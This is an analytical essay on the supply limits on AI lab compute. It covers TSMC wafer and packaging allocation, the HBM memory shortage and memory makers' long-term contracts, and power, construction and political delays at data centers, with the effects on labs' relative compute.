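TSMC doesn't disclose how many wafers each customer buys or how much CoWoS capacity it has, so analysts have to estimate both. For wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer. N3 brought in $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which implies about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. The estimate rises to 471,000 at $17,000 and falls to 364,000 at $22,000. Epoch AI then adjusts for TSMC's roughly 90% share of world capacity to get a global total.

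To calculate demand for wafers, Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each designer sold, then uses the size of the dies and the proportion that work to work out how many wafers those chips needed. It also shifts each quarter's sales back in time, because the wafers are made months before the chips are finished. Its figures for CoWoS capacity are cruder, because it takes year-end figures from press reports and draws a straight line between them.

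Epoch AI's figures for N3 wafers in 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's own count, depending on the quarter, which gives some idea of the likely error. Errors of this size matter little to the main finding for that year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 but about 12% of leading-edge wafers, and no plausible wafer price would make those two shares equal.

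The increase from 11% to nearly 60% is less reliable, because the two percentages measure different things. Epoch AI counts only accelerators from four designers, as a share of N3 and N5 wafers combined. SemiAnalysis also counts the processors and networking chips that go with accelerators, as a share of N3 wafers alone. By Epoch AI's figures, N3 made up about 37% of leading-edge wafers in 2025. At that mix, 60% of N3 would be 22% of the total, plus whatever AI still used on N5. That would be at least double the earlier share, but still far from a majority of leading-edge wafers.

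The 86% figure for 2027 is a forecast from SemiAnalysis's own model. It assumes that phone makers will move many of their designs to N2 on schedule and that AI chip designers will be able to use the N3 wafers they want. A delay to Rubin or a memory shortage could easily lower it. AI will probably take most of N3 in 2027, but the exact share is uncertain.

### How TSMC divides its capacity

In April, Wei said that although capacity was tight, TSMC did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Chiam and colleagues, however, call TSMC a kingmaker and report that AI customers are getting clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. AI chips have larger dies and more complex packaging, so they bring TSMC more revenue, and they account for most of its growth. Both accounts can be true if TSMC favours AI as a business but doesn't deliberately favour one AI customer over another.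 Outsiders cannot check whether it deliberately favours particular AI customers.

In July, Wei said that each customer tells TSMC how much it expects to need. He believes that each is being truthful, but that the total is too high because every chief executive is aggressive. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate. It talks to the cloud companies that will buy the chips and checks the progress of their data centers, including the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October, it had sent teams to the United States to look at construction and electricity supply.

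In the earlier two-lab example, lab B could get a larger share by inflating its order. TSMC's checks should make this harder. They probably also favour designers whose customers have buildings and power ready, although Wei did not describe the checks as a rule for dividing wafers.

Price plays a smaller part in allocating TSMC's wafers than it would in an auction. TSMC earned a gross margin of 67.7% in the second quarter, while Wei put the memory makers' margin at 86%. He ruled out a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase, saying customers could not survive it. TSMC evidently charges less than the most desperate buyer would pay, so a chip designer with a lot of cash can't be sure of getting more wafers. Past orders and a long relationship with TSMC presumably matter a good deal.

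TSMC's capacity is divided very unequally. Supply-chain sources told Chen that Nvidia and Apple still had the largest share of its advanced wafers and packaging, although Amazon's Annapurna Labs had recently gained more N3 capacity. In the DIGITIMES forecast for 2027, Nvidia remains the largest CoWoS customer. Broadcom and MediaTek, which both work on Google's TPUs, together need 393,000 CoWoS wafers, or 18% of the total. Nvidia's demand grows by 400,000 wafers in a single year, slightly more than those two companies need combined.

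These decisions affect labs only indirectly, but they can still change the compute ratio. Nvidia's chips may go to almost any lab, depending on which cloud company buys them. Trainium chips mostly go into Amazon's data centers, where Anthropic is the main lab using them. If TSMC moved N3 wafers from Nvidia to Annapurna, Anthropic would probably get more compute and OpenAI or xAI would get less, even if TSMC didn't consider any of these labs when deciding.

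### Taking wafers from phones

One objection to the second premise is that an AI chip designer doesn't need a new fab if it can take over wafers that would have been used for phone chips. This would increase the number of accelerators within months without changing TSMC's total output.

Chiam and colleagues expect phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. They estimate that if TSMC gave 5% of these, about 22,000, to AI chips instead, it could make roughly 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more TPUv7s. With 25%, it could make 1.5 million more TPUs or 700,000 more Rubins. That is only about six Rubins per wafer, compared with up to 25 B200s from an N5 wafer, perhaps because the calculation includes the N3 processors and networking chips that go with each GPU.

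At 2.3 H100e each, 0.3 million TPUv7s equal about 0.7 million H100e, more than half of what Anthropic was probably using at the end of 2025. The 1.5 million TPUs in the larger case would equal nearly 3.5 million H100e, twice OpenAI's estimated compute at that time. So if one lab received most of the reallocated chips, even a modest loss for phone makers could change the compute ratio considerably.

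The objection was strongest in 2024 and 2025. When AI used 11% of leading-edge wafers, AI chip designers could in principle have increased their supply ninefold by displacing everyone else. There is much less room for this on N3 alone. If AI uses just under 60% of N3 output, taking every remaining wafer would increase its supply by about 70%, and if it uses 86%, by only 16%. TSMC could make more N3 wafers available by continuing to convert N5 tools, but those conversions take time and reduce the supply of Blackwell.

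TSMC's accounts suggest that AI has so far mostly taken new capacity rather than capacity that phones already used. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and other processors, rose from about $21.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $31.8 billion in the third. Phone revenue rose from $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion, based on the shares in TSMC's first-quarter results and in Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Phone makers may still have lost N3 wafers, since some of their revenue has moved to N2. TSMC expects to more than double its N2 output in 2027, which should let more phone makers leave N3.

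Weaker phone sales could free more wafers without anyone having to outbid a phone maker. As of March, phone chip designers had placed orders assuming that unit sales would grow slightly, but Chiam and colleagues already saw signs of a fall of more than 10%. The main cause of that fall is expensive memory, which raises phone prices. The wafers would therefore become available because memory is scarce, and an AI chip designer could use them only if it also found more HBM.

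## High-bandwidth memory

Every leading designer uses HBM in its accelerators, and only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. A shortage therefore affects all the labs, whichever chips they use, but it is less clear whether it affects them equally.

An accelerator can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. Suppose a chip runs a model with 100 gigabytes of parameters. It has to read nearly all of them from memory to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). If the memory delivers 5 terabytes a second, each reading takes a fiftieth of a second, so a user gets at most 50 tokens a second. Doubling the memory's speed would double that limit, but a faster processor wouldn't raise it. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users with each reading, but the chip also has to store data about each user's conversation, so the amount of memory limits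 how many it can serve at once.

### How the makers build a stack

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. Manufacturers make DRAM dies on silicon wafers, thin them, and run tiny metal connections vertically through the silicon. They then stack the dies on a base die, which manages data traffic between the memory and the processor. Micron's version of HBM4, the newest generation on sale, has 12 DRAM dies that together hold 36 gigabytes, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). Micron has also sent customers samples of a 16-die stack that holds 48 gigabytes.

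Taller stacks are harder to make because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer independently had a 99% chance of working, 89% of 12-layer stacks would work, but only 85% of 16-layer ones. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues reported that memory makers were also struggling to produce HBM4 with acceptable yields at the speed Nvidia wanted, about 11 gigabits per second per connection.

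One bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as one bit of DDR5, and the ratio rises with each generation, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Chiam and colleagues put the ratio at nearly four for HBM4 and expect it to be higher for HBM4E, which follows in 2027. HBM needs more capacity because its vertical connections take up room on each die and failed stacks waste good dies. Samsung expects the dies for HBM4E and the later HBM5 to be larger and need many more wiring layers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors*.

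To see how this affects total output, suppose a memory maker processes 100 wafers a month, each able to hold one unit of ordinary memory.

| Wafers moved to HBM | Ordinary memory | HBM at 3 to 1 | Total at 3 to 1 | Total at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 | 85 |
| 40 | 60 | 13.3 | 73.3 | 70 |

Making one more unit of HBM means making three or four fewer units of ordinary memory. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM made up about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. At these ratios, producing that 9% would take 23% to 28% of DRAM wafers. If memory makers doubled HBM output without adding wafers, their output of ordinary memory would fall by 30% to 40%.

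Weak sales of phones and PCs therefore make room for much less HBM than the amount of ordinary memory they free. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but the same wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet 20% to 27% of that demand. A 10% fall, which is closer to what they expect, would provide 8% to 11%, and they think the memory makers have already allowed for a fall of about this size.

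AI servers also need ordinary memory. Nvidia's new Vera processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor. A rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors would hold about 55 terabytes of ordinary memory and 21 terabytes of HBM. Moving too many wafers to HBM could therefore leave too little ordinary memory to complete the servers that accelerators go into.

### The shortage of 2025

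China was a major buyer of HBM in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks there that December alone, worth about $1.4 billion. New American export controls then largely closed the Chinese market. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon absorbed any supply this freed, increasing their purchases so quickly that they used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Nvidia's share alone rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025.

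The designers were making more chips and putting more memory in each one. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with the B200's 192. The memory for 70,000 B200s in the earlier example would supply only about 47,000 B300s. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, a later Nvidia chip, to carry about four times as much as the B300. AMD is adding 50% more memory from one generation to the next, while Google and Amazon are moving from 8-layer to 12-layer memory stacks.

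The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of component costs grew from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. At that share, a 50% rise in HBM prices would raise a chip's component costs by about a third.

### When ordinary memory became more profitable

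A wafer of HBM holds about a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory, so HBM has to sell for about three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. Suppose ordinary memory sells for $1 per unit and customers have agreed to pay $5 per unit for HBM. A wafer that can hold one unit of ordinary memory earns $1 that way, or $1.67 as HBM. If the price of ordinary memory then rises to $3 while the HBM contract stays at $5, the wafer earns $3 as ordinary memory, almost twice what it earns as HBM.

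Something similar happened in 2026. By December 2025, Micron had already agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM. Its average DRAM price then rose by around 20%, 65% and 60% in three successive quarters, slightly more than tripling in all, according to Micron's reports and *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Between the first and second of those quarters, the gross margin of the Micron unit that sells HBM and other memory for large cloud companies rose from 66% to 74%, while that of the phone and PC unit rose from 54% to 79%. This evidence is indirect, since neither unit sells only one kind of memory, but it agrees with the conclusion of Chiam and colleagues that buyers would have to pay more than the contracted price to get the makers to move more wafers to HBM.

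HBM output still grew. Chiam and colleagues found that it was taking most of the new DRAM wafer capacity, presumably because the makers had orders to fill and wanted to keep Nvidia as a customer. They expected the incentive problem to come up in the 2027 price talks, and it apparently did. Samsung sold all its 2027 HBM at its target price, and customers kept asking for more (권, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, 2026). SK hynix said its 2027 prices should narrow the gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). Higher HBM prices should lead the makers to shift wafers back to HBM from ordinary memory.

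Building more factories takes longer. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Micron raised its capital budget for the fiscal year from $18 billion to $27 billion. Yet between December and March, it raised its forecast for 2026 growth in the industry's DRAM output only from about 20% to the low 20s. Late in 2026 its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, still expected supply to grow in the low-20% range in both 2027 and 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*. Micron expects new capacity in Idaho and at Tongluo in Taiwan in mid-2027, and more in Japan and Idaho a year later, but each site will need time to reach full output. It therefore seems fairly safe to assume that money cannot quickly increase the supply of HBM through 2027.

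### The long-term agreements

Memory customers used to sign agreements lasting about a year, but many now sign for five years. Micron announced its first five-year agreement in March 2026 and had 26 long-term agreements by the end of September. The first 16 customers included four hyperscalers and nine smaller automotive suppliers, so the agreements cover much more than AI chips.

Most of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer has to pay for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants it. In many of them, the price changes every quarter but stays between a minimum and a maximum, as Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* explains. In the contracts Micron disclosed in June, the maximum was close to the market price that spring. The minimum was high enough to give Micron a better gross margin than its best in any earlier boom, which was in the low 60% range. Later contracts have higher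 maximums. Some agreements fix the price instead, and others specify only a volume.

By June, customers had also given Micron about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit (bank guarantees), according to S&P Global (2026). Their contracts gave Micron at least $100 billion in legally enforceable revenue. By late September, customers' upfront commitments had reached $32 billion, about a fifth of the roughly $150 billion in contracted revenue, according to The Standard's *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. Micron is due to return the deposits later in the contracts.

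The three makers' statements in late 2026 are similar, but they don't all describe the same kind of commitment.

| Maker | Agreements | How much they cover | HBM already sold | Tight supply expected until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 14 major customers | Over half of total capacity in 2027 and in 2028 | 2027 settled; through 2029 if deals under negotiation count | 2030 |
| Samsung | 10 signed, 10 under negotiation | Target of 60–70% of capacity through 2030 | All of 2027 | At least 2028 |
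| Micron | 26 by September, more since | Reportedly over 35% of expected revenue to 2030 | Most of 2027 | At least 2028 |

The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026) reports that SK hynix expects a shortage through 2030. Dünya's *Micron’da yapay zekâ talebi 32 milyar dolara çıktı* gives Micron's revenue share. eTeknix's *Samsung Has Reportedly Sold All Its DRAM for 2027* (2026) describes up to 70% of Samsung's 2030 supply as already committed, but Samsung called this a target.

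SK hynix also hasn't signed contracts for all the capacity it calls "sold out" through 2029. Signed agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and it gave no such figure for 2029. It plans to keep the contracted share at about that level and use the rest flexibly, according to 이 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 사실상 완판"*. SK hynix considers the deals under negotiation very likely to go through because they follow customers' actual purchasing plans, but customers can change those plans before they sign.

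SK hynix also says demand for its HBM is double what it can supply. Some of this demand may be inflated, since buyers expect to get less than they ask for. Industry sources estimated that memory buyers usually get 60% to 70% of the volume they wanted, according to a DIGITIMES report relayed by 鲍 (2026) in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份”*.

### What the contracts do to compute ratios

If memory became more expensive and every buyer paid the market price, each lab's share of new compute would stay about the same. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimates that memory accounts for roughly 35% of spending on AI infrastructure. If its price doubled, a data center that used to cost $10 billion would cost $13.5 billion, so the same budget would buy 26% less compute. A lab with twice its rival's budget would still get twice as much new compute.

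Price ceilings can upset this. If one lab's cloud provider has a contract at the old memory price and its rival's does not, the first provider can still build the data center for $10 billion, so it gets 35% more for its money than the rival's provider. The lab benefits if its provider passes on the saving, or at least uses it to build more.

The contracted volumes probably matter more, because they set shares years before anyone knows which lab will need the chips. In 2027, with nearly all HBM sold, a chip designer without a contract can get little unless someone else gives up memory. More of the 2028 supply is still unsold. Suppose contracts cover half of that year's HBM and one designer has 60% of that half. It is sure of 30% of total output, but a designer with no contract could still get up to 50% by winning everything else. The uncontracted share will shrink as the makers sign more agreements.

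Chip designers may also find it hard to get HBM meant for a rival at short notice. HBM has to pass tests for each generation of accelerator, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026), a note by the consultancy Cortex Advisory. Nvidia approved HBM4 from all three makers in June 2026, but early estimates put SK hynix's share of the supply for Rubin at about 60–70% and Samsung's at 20–30%. A maker that has prepared its output for Rubin may not be able to switch it to a TPU quickly, even if Google offers to pay more.

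As with wafers, a chip designer's memory contract affects most labs only indirectly, though Google DeepMind's compute depends fairly closely on how much memory Google can get. A lab can also approach the memory makers directly. *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK hynix.

Even knowing when to ask for memory can be an advantage. The makers divided much of their 2027 output in July and August 2026, and some buyers didn't know. According to 鲍, those who knew kept quiet because they feared they would get less if more buyers asked.

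### Could the shortage turn into a glut?

For decades, the memory industry has moved from shortage to glut and back. High prices lead all the makers to expand, but their new factories take years to open. If demand has weakened by then, prices collapse, and the makers stop investing until memory becomes scarce again. On this view, forecasts of a shortage lasting until 2030 are to be expected near the top of a boom, especially from companies whose customers sign longer contracts when they believe such forecasts.

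All three makers are expanding, and expensive memory is already reducing demand for phones and PCs. If AI companies also cut their building plans, there could be too few buyers for much of the new capacity. Chinese manufacturers may add to the supply. Shares in memory makers fell sharply in October 2026 after CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, said it was adopting a new memory-cell design called 4F², according to UDN's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026).

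SK hynix says the risk of oversupply is limited because competitors cannot copy its HBM quickly and its expansion follows confirmed demand (UDN, *SK海力士反擊「需求攀峰論」 看好AI投資穩固至2027年後*). But even if CXMT makes no HBM, it could sell enough ordinary memory to lower the price. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would then earn relatively more from HBM and would probably move more wafers to it.

SK hynix made a similar argument in 2024, when its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said that making HBM only to order "cuts out the possibility of oversupply" (Jo, 2024, *'Our HBM chips are sold out until 2025': SK hynix CEO*). This doesn't seem right, since customers can order too much. Take-or-pay contracts protect the makers better, but they mainly move the loss to the customers, who would be left with memory they couldn't use. These contracts also leave nearly half of SK hynix's capacity uncovered.

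So far, SK hynix's forecasts have been too cautious. In October 2025 it expected HBM to stay in short supply through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). A year later, it expected the shortage to last through 2030. This counts somewhat against the sceptics, but the company extended its forecast as prices rose, so the forecast is not very strong evidence about 2029.

A glut would probably show first in ordinary memory, as falling prices and growing inventories. Micron had about 123 days of inventory in March 2026, so a figure well above that would be a warning. In HBM, the signs would be customers delaying deliveries, lower contract prices for 2028 than for 2027, or uncontracted output that nobody wanted. In October, however, SK hynix reported that its average DRAM price had risen by more than a quarter in three months, and Samsung reported more requests for HBM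 than it could meet.

If a glut came before 2030, a company that signed a contract in 2026 would still owe at least the minimum price for its agreed volume, while one that hadn't signed could buy the same memory for less. Labs renting from the company without a contract might then catch up, provided that company could also get processors, packaging and a data center with enough electricity.

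## Power and construction delays at data centers

Wafers and memory come from a few factories that supply everyone, but data centers depend on local utilities, builders and public officials. A problem at one site may therefore slow one lab without slowing its rivals, which counts against the premise that all the labs wait for the same scarce inputs.

### What a site needs

Most of the waiting times below come from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026). The longer transformer figure is from NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, and the construction time is from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

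| Requirement | Recent waiting time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas |
| Transformers | Over a year for most critical equipment; four to five years in the longer estimate |
| Gas turbines for on-site power | Several years |
| Cooling | No general figure; late chillers held up a New Jersey site for months |
| Permits | Very variable; eight months or more for gas plants in New Mexico |
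| Construction | 12–18 months |
| Skilled labour | No standard wait; developers bring in workers from elsewhere |

These waits overlap, so the slowest one usually determines the opening date. Even so, more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data center.

Connecting a new data center to the grid is slow because the utility may first have to build power lines and power stations. Many developers therefore generate electricity on site, usually from gas. They still need transformers, which change the voltage and are scarce. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out of their main equipment for the next three to four years. Hitachi Energy announced a new American plant in September 2025, but it is unlikely to open before 2028.

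Cooling can delay a site whose walls and roof are already up. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the neocloud Nebius 100 megawatts (MW) by the end of 2025. The building went up quickly, but in mid-December only about 25 MW had power, and workers were still installing chillers for the next 25. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if it sees no cooling or power equipment by then.

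Labour is harder to measure. Thousands of people worked around the clock on data centers for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, where employers pay inflated wages and provide housing. Prefabricated units reduce the work on site.

### Converting gigawatts into H100e

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.743 million H100 equivalents (H100e) on 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That is about 0.92 million H100e per gigawatt, or roughly 1,090 watts per H100e. The 90% interval for OpenAI's compute gives 0.66 to 1.15 million H100e per gigawatt.

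The number of H100e per gigawatt rises as chips become more efficient. A year earlier, OpenAI had an estimated 386,000 H100e on 0.6 GW, or 0.64 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the sites OpenAI is developing with Oracle, SoftBank and others, projects that a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 4.2 million H100e on 2 GW by the end of 2028, or 2.1 million per gigawatt.

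A late site can partly make up for the delay by opening with newer chips. At the 2025 rate of improvement, a one-gigawatt site that opens a year late would hold about 40% more compute than originally planned, but the lab would have no compute from it during that year.

Developers also measure power in two ways. The Shackelford campus has 1.4 GW for computing equipment, but about 2 GW in total, including cooling. Comparing one lab's equipment power with another's total power could therefore show a lead of about 40% where none exists.

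### Shared backlogs and local delays

A shortage of transformers, like a shortage of wafers, slows every buyer, but not equally, because manufacturers give places in the queue to buyers who pay early. Prepayments of 10–15% are now standard for on-site power systems, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. These prepayments mainly hurt smaller developers, since the large cloud companies behind the leading labs can generally afford them.

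Permit problems, waits in a particular utility's queue, storms and building errors can delay one lab without delaying the others. Suppose two labs have 2 million H100e each, and each is about to open a site with another million. If a transformer shortage delays both sites by six months, the labs still have equal compute. But if a storm delays only one site by six months, the other lab has 1.5 times as much compute during that time.

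Large sites make such delays matter more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI's Abilene campus is to have about a million H100 equivalents when complete, more than half of all the compute the lab was using at the end of 2025. A lab with several large sites is safer, because unrelated problems are unlikely to delay all of them. But OpenAI's sites share some partners, and in December 2025 Oracle postponed delivery of several of the sites from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*.

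### Denton, New Mexico and Memphis

The clearest documented case of a late site for OpenAI is in Denton, Texas. Core Scientific was converting a former bitcoin mine there for CoreWeave, which planned to rent the capacity to OpenAI. In late 2024, Core Scientific expected to begin deliveries to CoreWeave by mid-2025. It later promised 250 MW by the end of 2025. Permitting problems and design changes for Nvidia's new servers delayed the project, and then rain and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete and added another 60 days, according to TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025).

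By mid-January 2026, CoreWeave had more than 16,000 GPUs running at its delayed Texas data center for OpenAI (TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026)). If they were Blackwells, they amounted to about 40,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI has since estimated the site at 253,000 H100e and 262 MW of equipment power. If all of that capacity had been running at the end of 2025, with nothing else changed, OpenAI would have had almost 1.7 times Anthropic's compute instead of 1.5 times. The higher ratio is an upper limit, because OpenAI may have received some of the missing chips at other sites.

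The delay in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, could be much longer. This Oracle campus, also meant for OpenAI, was originally due to start operating in the last quarter of 2026. Its developers planned two gas plants that would each emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules, but state regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 the regulators postponed their decision and ordered a public hearing, and in April Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in favour of fuel cells.

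Fuel cells would be cleaner, but they also need gas, and the campus had no pipeline. New Mexico refused to allow one across state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. In June, Oracle still promised delivery in the first half of 2027, which looks optimistic.

The developer of Shackelford, another OpenAI campus, promised the first building for late 2026. SynMax, which analyses satellite images, thought December 2027 was the earliest likely date, according to Index.vn. Epoch AI saw workers roofing that building in April 2026, so SynMax may have been too pessimistic.

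Some OpenAI sites have gone well. At Abilene, builders finished the first two buildings within 12 months of starting vertical construction, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

xAI built its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis by converting a warehouse, and used on-site gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid to supply all its power. It opened in August 2024. Epoch AI expected its larger neighbour, Colossus 2, to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, and by November it was the largest AI data center in the world. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably bought transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese manufacturer Sieyuan, which would have helped it avoid the queues at Western suppliers.

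However, building data centers quickly did not give xAI a lead in total compute, because a fast builder still has to find a chip supplier and pay for the chips.

### Sending the chips elsewhere

On 22 October 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, reportedly told a press session in Berlin that when a site is late, its compute goes somewhere else. This is a paraphrase by Nick Patience, the analyst whose question Huang was answering, so Huang's exact words are uncertain. The reason he gave was that Nvidia's systems use a standard architecture, so any site built for them can presumably take the chips.

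The claim plausibly describes what Nvidia can do before delivery, but it is less clear how often this happens, since a replacement site needs spare power and suitable cooling. Nvidia says a new prebuilt unit will cut installation time from six months to 14 days (The Business Times, *Nvidia CEO Huang pitches Europe to adopt AI in all industries*, 2026). The unit suits projects below a gigawatt, and the customer still has to supply the electricity.

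The compute ratio depends on who gets the redirected chips. Suppose labs A and B each have 2 million H100e and each expect 500,000 more, but A's new site is late.

| What happens to A's new chips | A's compute (million H100e) | B's compute (million H100e) | B's compute ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another site runs them for A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| They wait in storage | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| A company outside the leading labs gets them | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
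| B gets them | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Redirecting the chips keeps the world's total compute from falling, but it can make the delay worse for A. If the chips are kept in storage, A has them when its building is ready. If B gets them, A must rejoin the queue unless its contract guarantees replacements.

Nvidia loses little in this case because it still sells the chips, but the cloud company with the unfinished building loses rent. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, warned that delays by an outside developer would severely reduce quarterly revenue (iTiger's *US AI Data Center Narrative Shifts*). The lab loses months of research or sales, and even if its contract provides compensation, it may not be able to buy equivalent compute in time. Utilities often pay nothing when they deliver power late, even to developers that have made billion-dollar commitments, according to SemiAnalysis.

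A lab can also leave a site that is behind schedule. Microsoft reportedly reduced its contracts with CoreWeave because of the delays at Denton, and OpenAI later agreed to lease servers there. At Abilene, OpenAI withdrew from a planned expansion, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site.

A lab can replace a lot of compute by renting from a willing rival, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 from xAI, but such large blocks are rare. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for data centers of 20 to 30 MW. At the end-2025 rate of H100e per MW, each would hold only 18,000 to 28,000 H100e, less than 2% of what OpenAI was using in September 2026.

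### Political limits

In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused approvals for connecting data centers to the state's grid and ordered an audit of proposed projects. In September he also paused environmental permits. Regulators resumed those permits in November, after the grid operator ERCOT collected the information it needed on community impacts, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. This does not by itself mean that grid approvals have restarted. ERCOT is due to report its full findings on 10 December.

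SpaceX received an air permit for a planned $24 billion data center in Texas almost as soon as permitting resumed (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Other companies may have only a short time to get permits, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes new rules.

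Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* lists Texas among nine states whose current or incoming governors have imposed or promised a pause on new data centers. Together these states have 158.6 GW of planned data center capacity. Most of the newly elected governors want temporary pauses rather than permanent bans, and some would have to negotiate with Republican legislators.

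The 41% in the title probably overstates the effect on construction, because developers announce far more sites than they build. In April, ERCOT was considering requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times Texas's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of data-center demand there as phantom. After the election, Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research estimated that about 13 GW in Texas was immediately at risk. Doan, Ford and Eckhouse report in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election* that he expected projects with power but no state environmental permit to be delayed by 12 to 18 months.

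Sites already under construction are less exposed. Cleanview counts 56.7 GW of data centers under construction nationwide. If they all housed AI chips, with as much compute per gigawatt as OpenAI had in 2025, they would hold about 52 million H100e, 2.6 times all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of that year. Some will house other equipment, but a pause on new sites would probably have little effect on total compute before 2028. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who welcomes the opposition to data centers, also said that stopping new projects might not delay AI much, partly because companies already have so much compute (Mint).

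The pauses could still change how much compute labs have relative to one another. According to Cleanview, all of OpenAI's planned data centers are in states where the new governor supported a pause. In New Mexico, the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, has promised strict standards for any new permits, and the gas plants for OpenAI's campus there still need a permit. Most other large AI companies also have projects in the affected states, but Meta also has its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and Google plans to invest $15 billion in Malaysia. Companies with more locations to choose from should lose less time.

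### Does power or chip supply bind first?

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) presents energy as the bottleneck for AI, though it argues that the United States has enough electricity but has trouble delivering it. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts global AI capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025.

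*Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate found 140 data centers due to open in 2026, with a total capacity of 16 GW, and expected 30–50% to be late. The Financial Times used SynMax's satellite data to report that major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would be more than three months late (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*).

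Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline counts many speculative sites that were never likely to open in 2026. Over six months, they changed their forecast for hyperscalers' North American sites by only about 1%, and their forecast for rented sites by less than 5%. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this one. But much of the capacity in Sightline's report showed no sign of construction, so delays to that capacity would be weak evidence of delays at the sites where labs expect to run their chips.

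Companies can also pay for their own power plants instead of relying on the grid. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a power plant for a separate 1 GW data center at about $5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Denton cost $9.9 billion for 262 MW, or about $38 billion per gigawatt, so the plant would add about 13% to the cost of a site like Denton. That is a small added cost for a lab that has customers waiting and can open a year earlier as a result.

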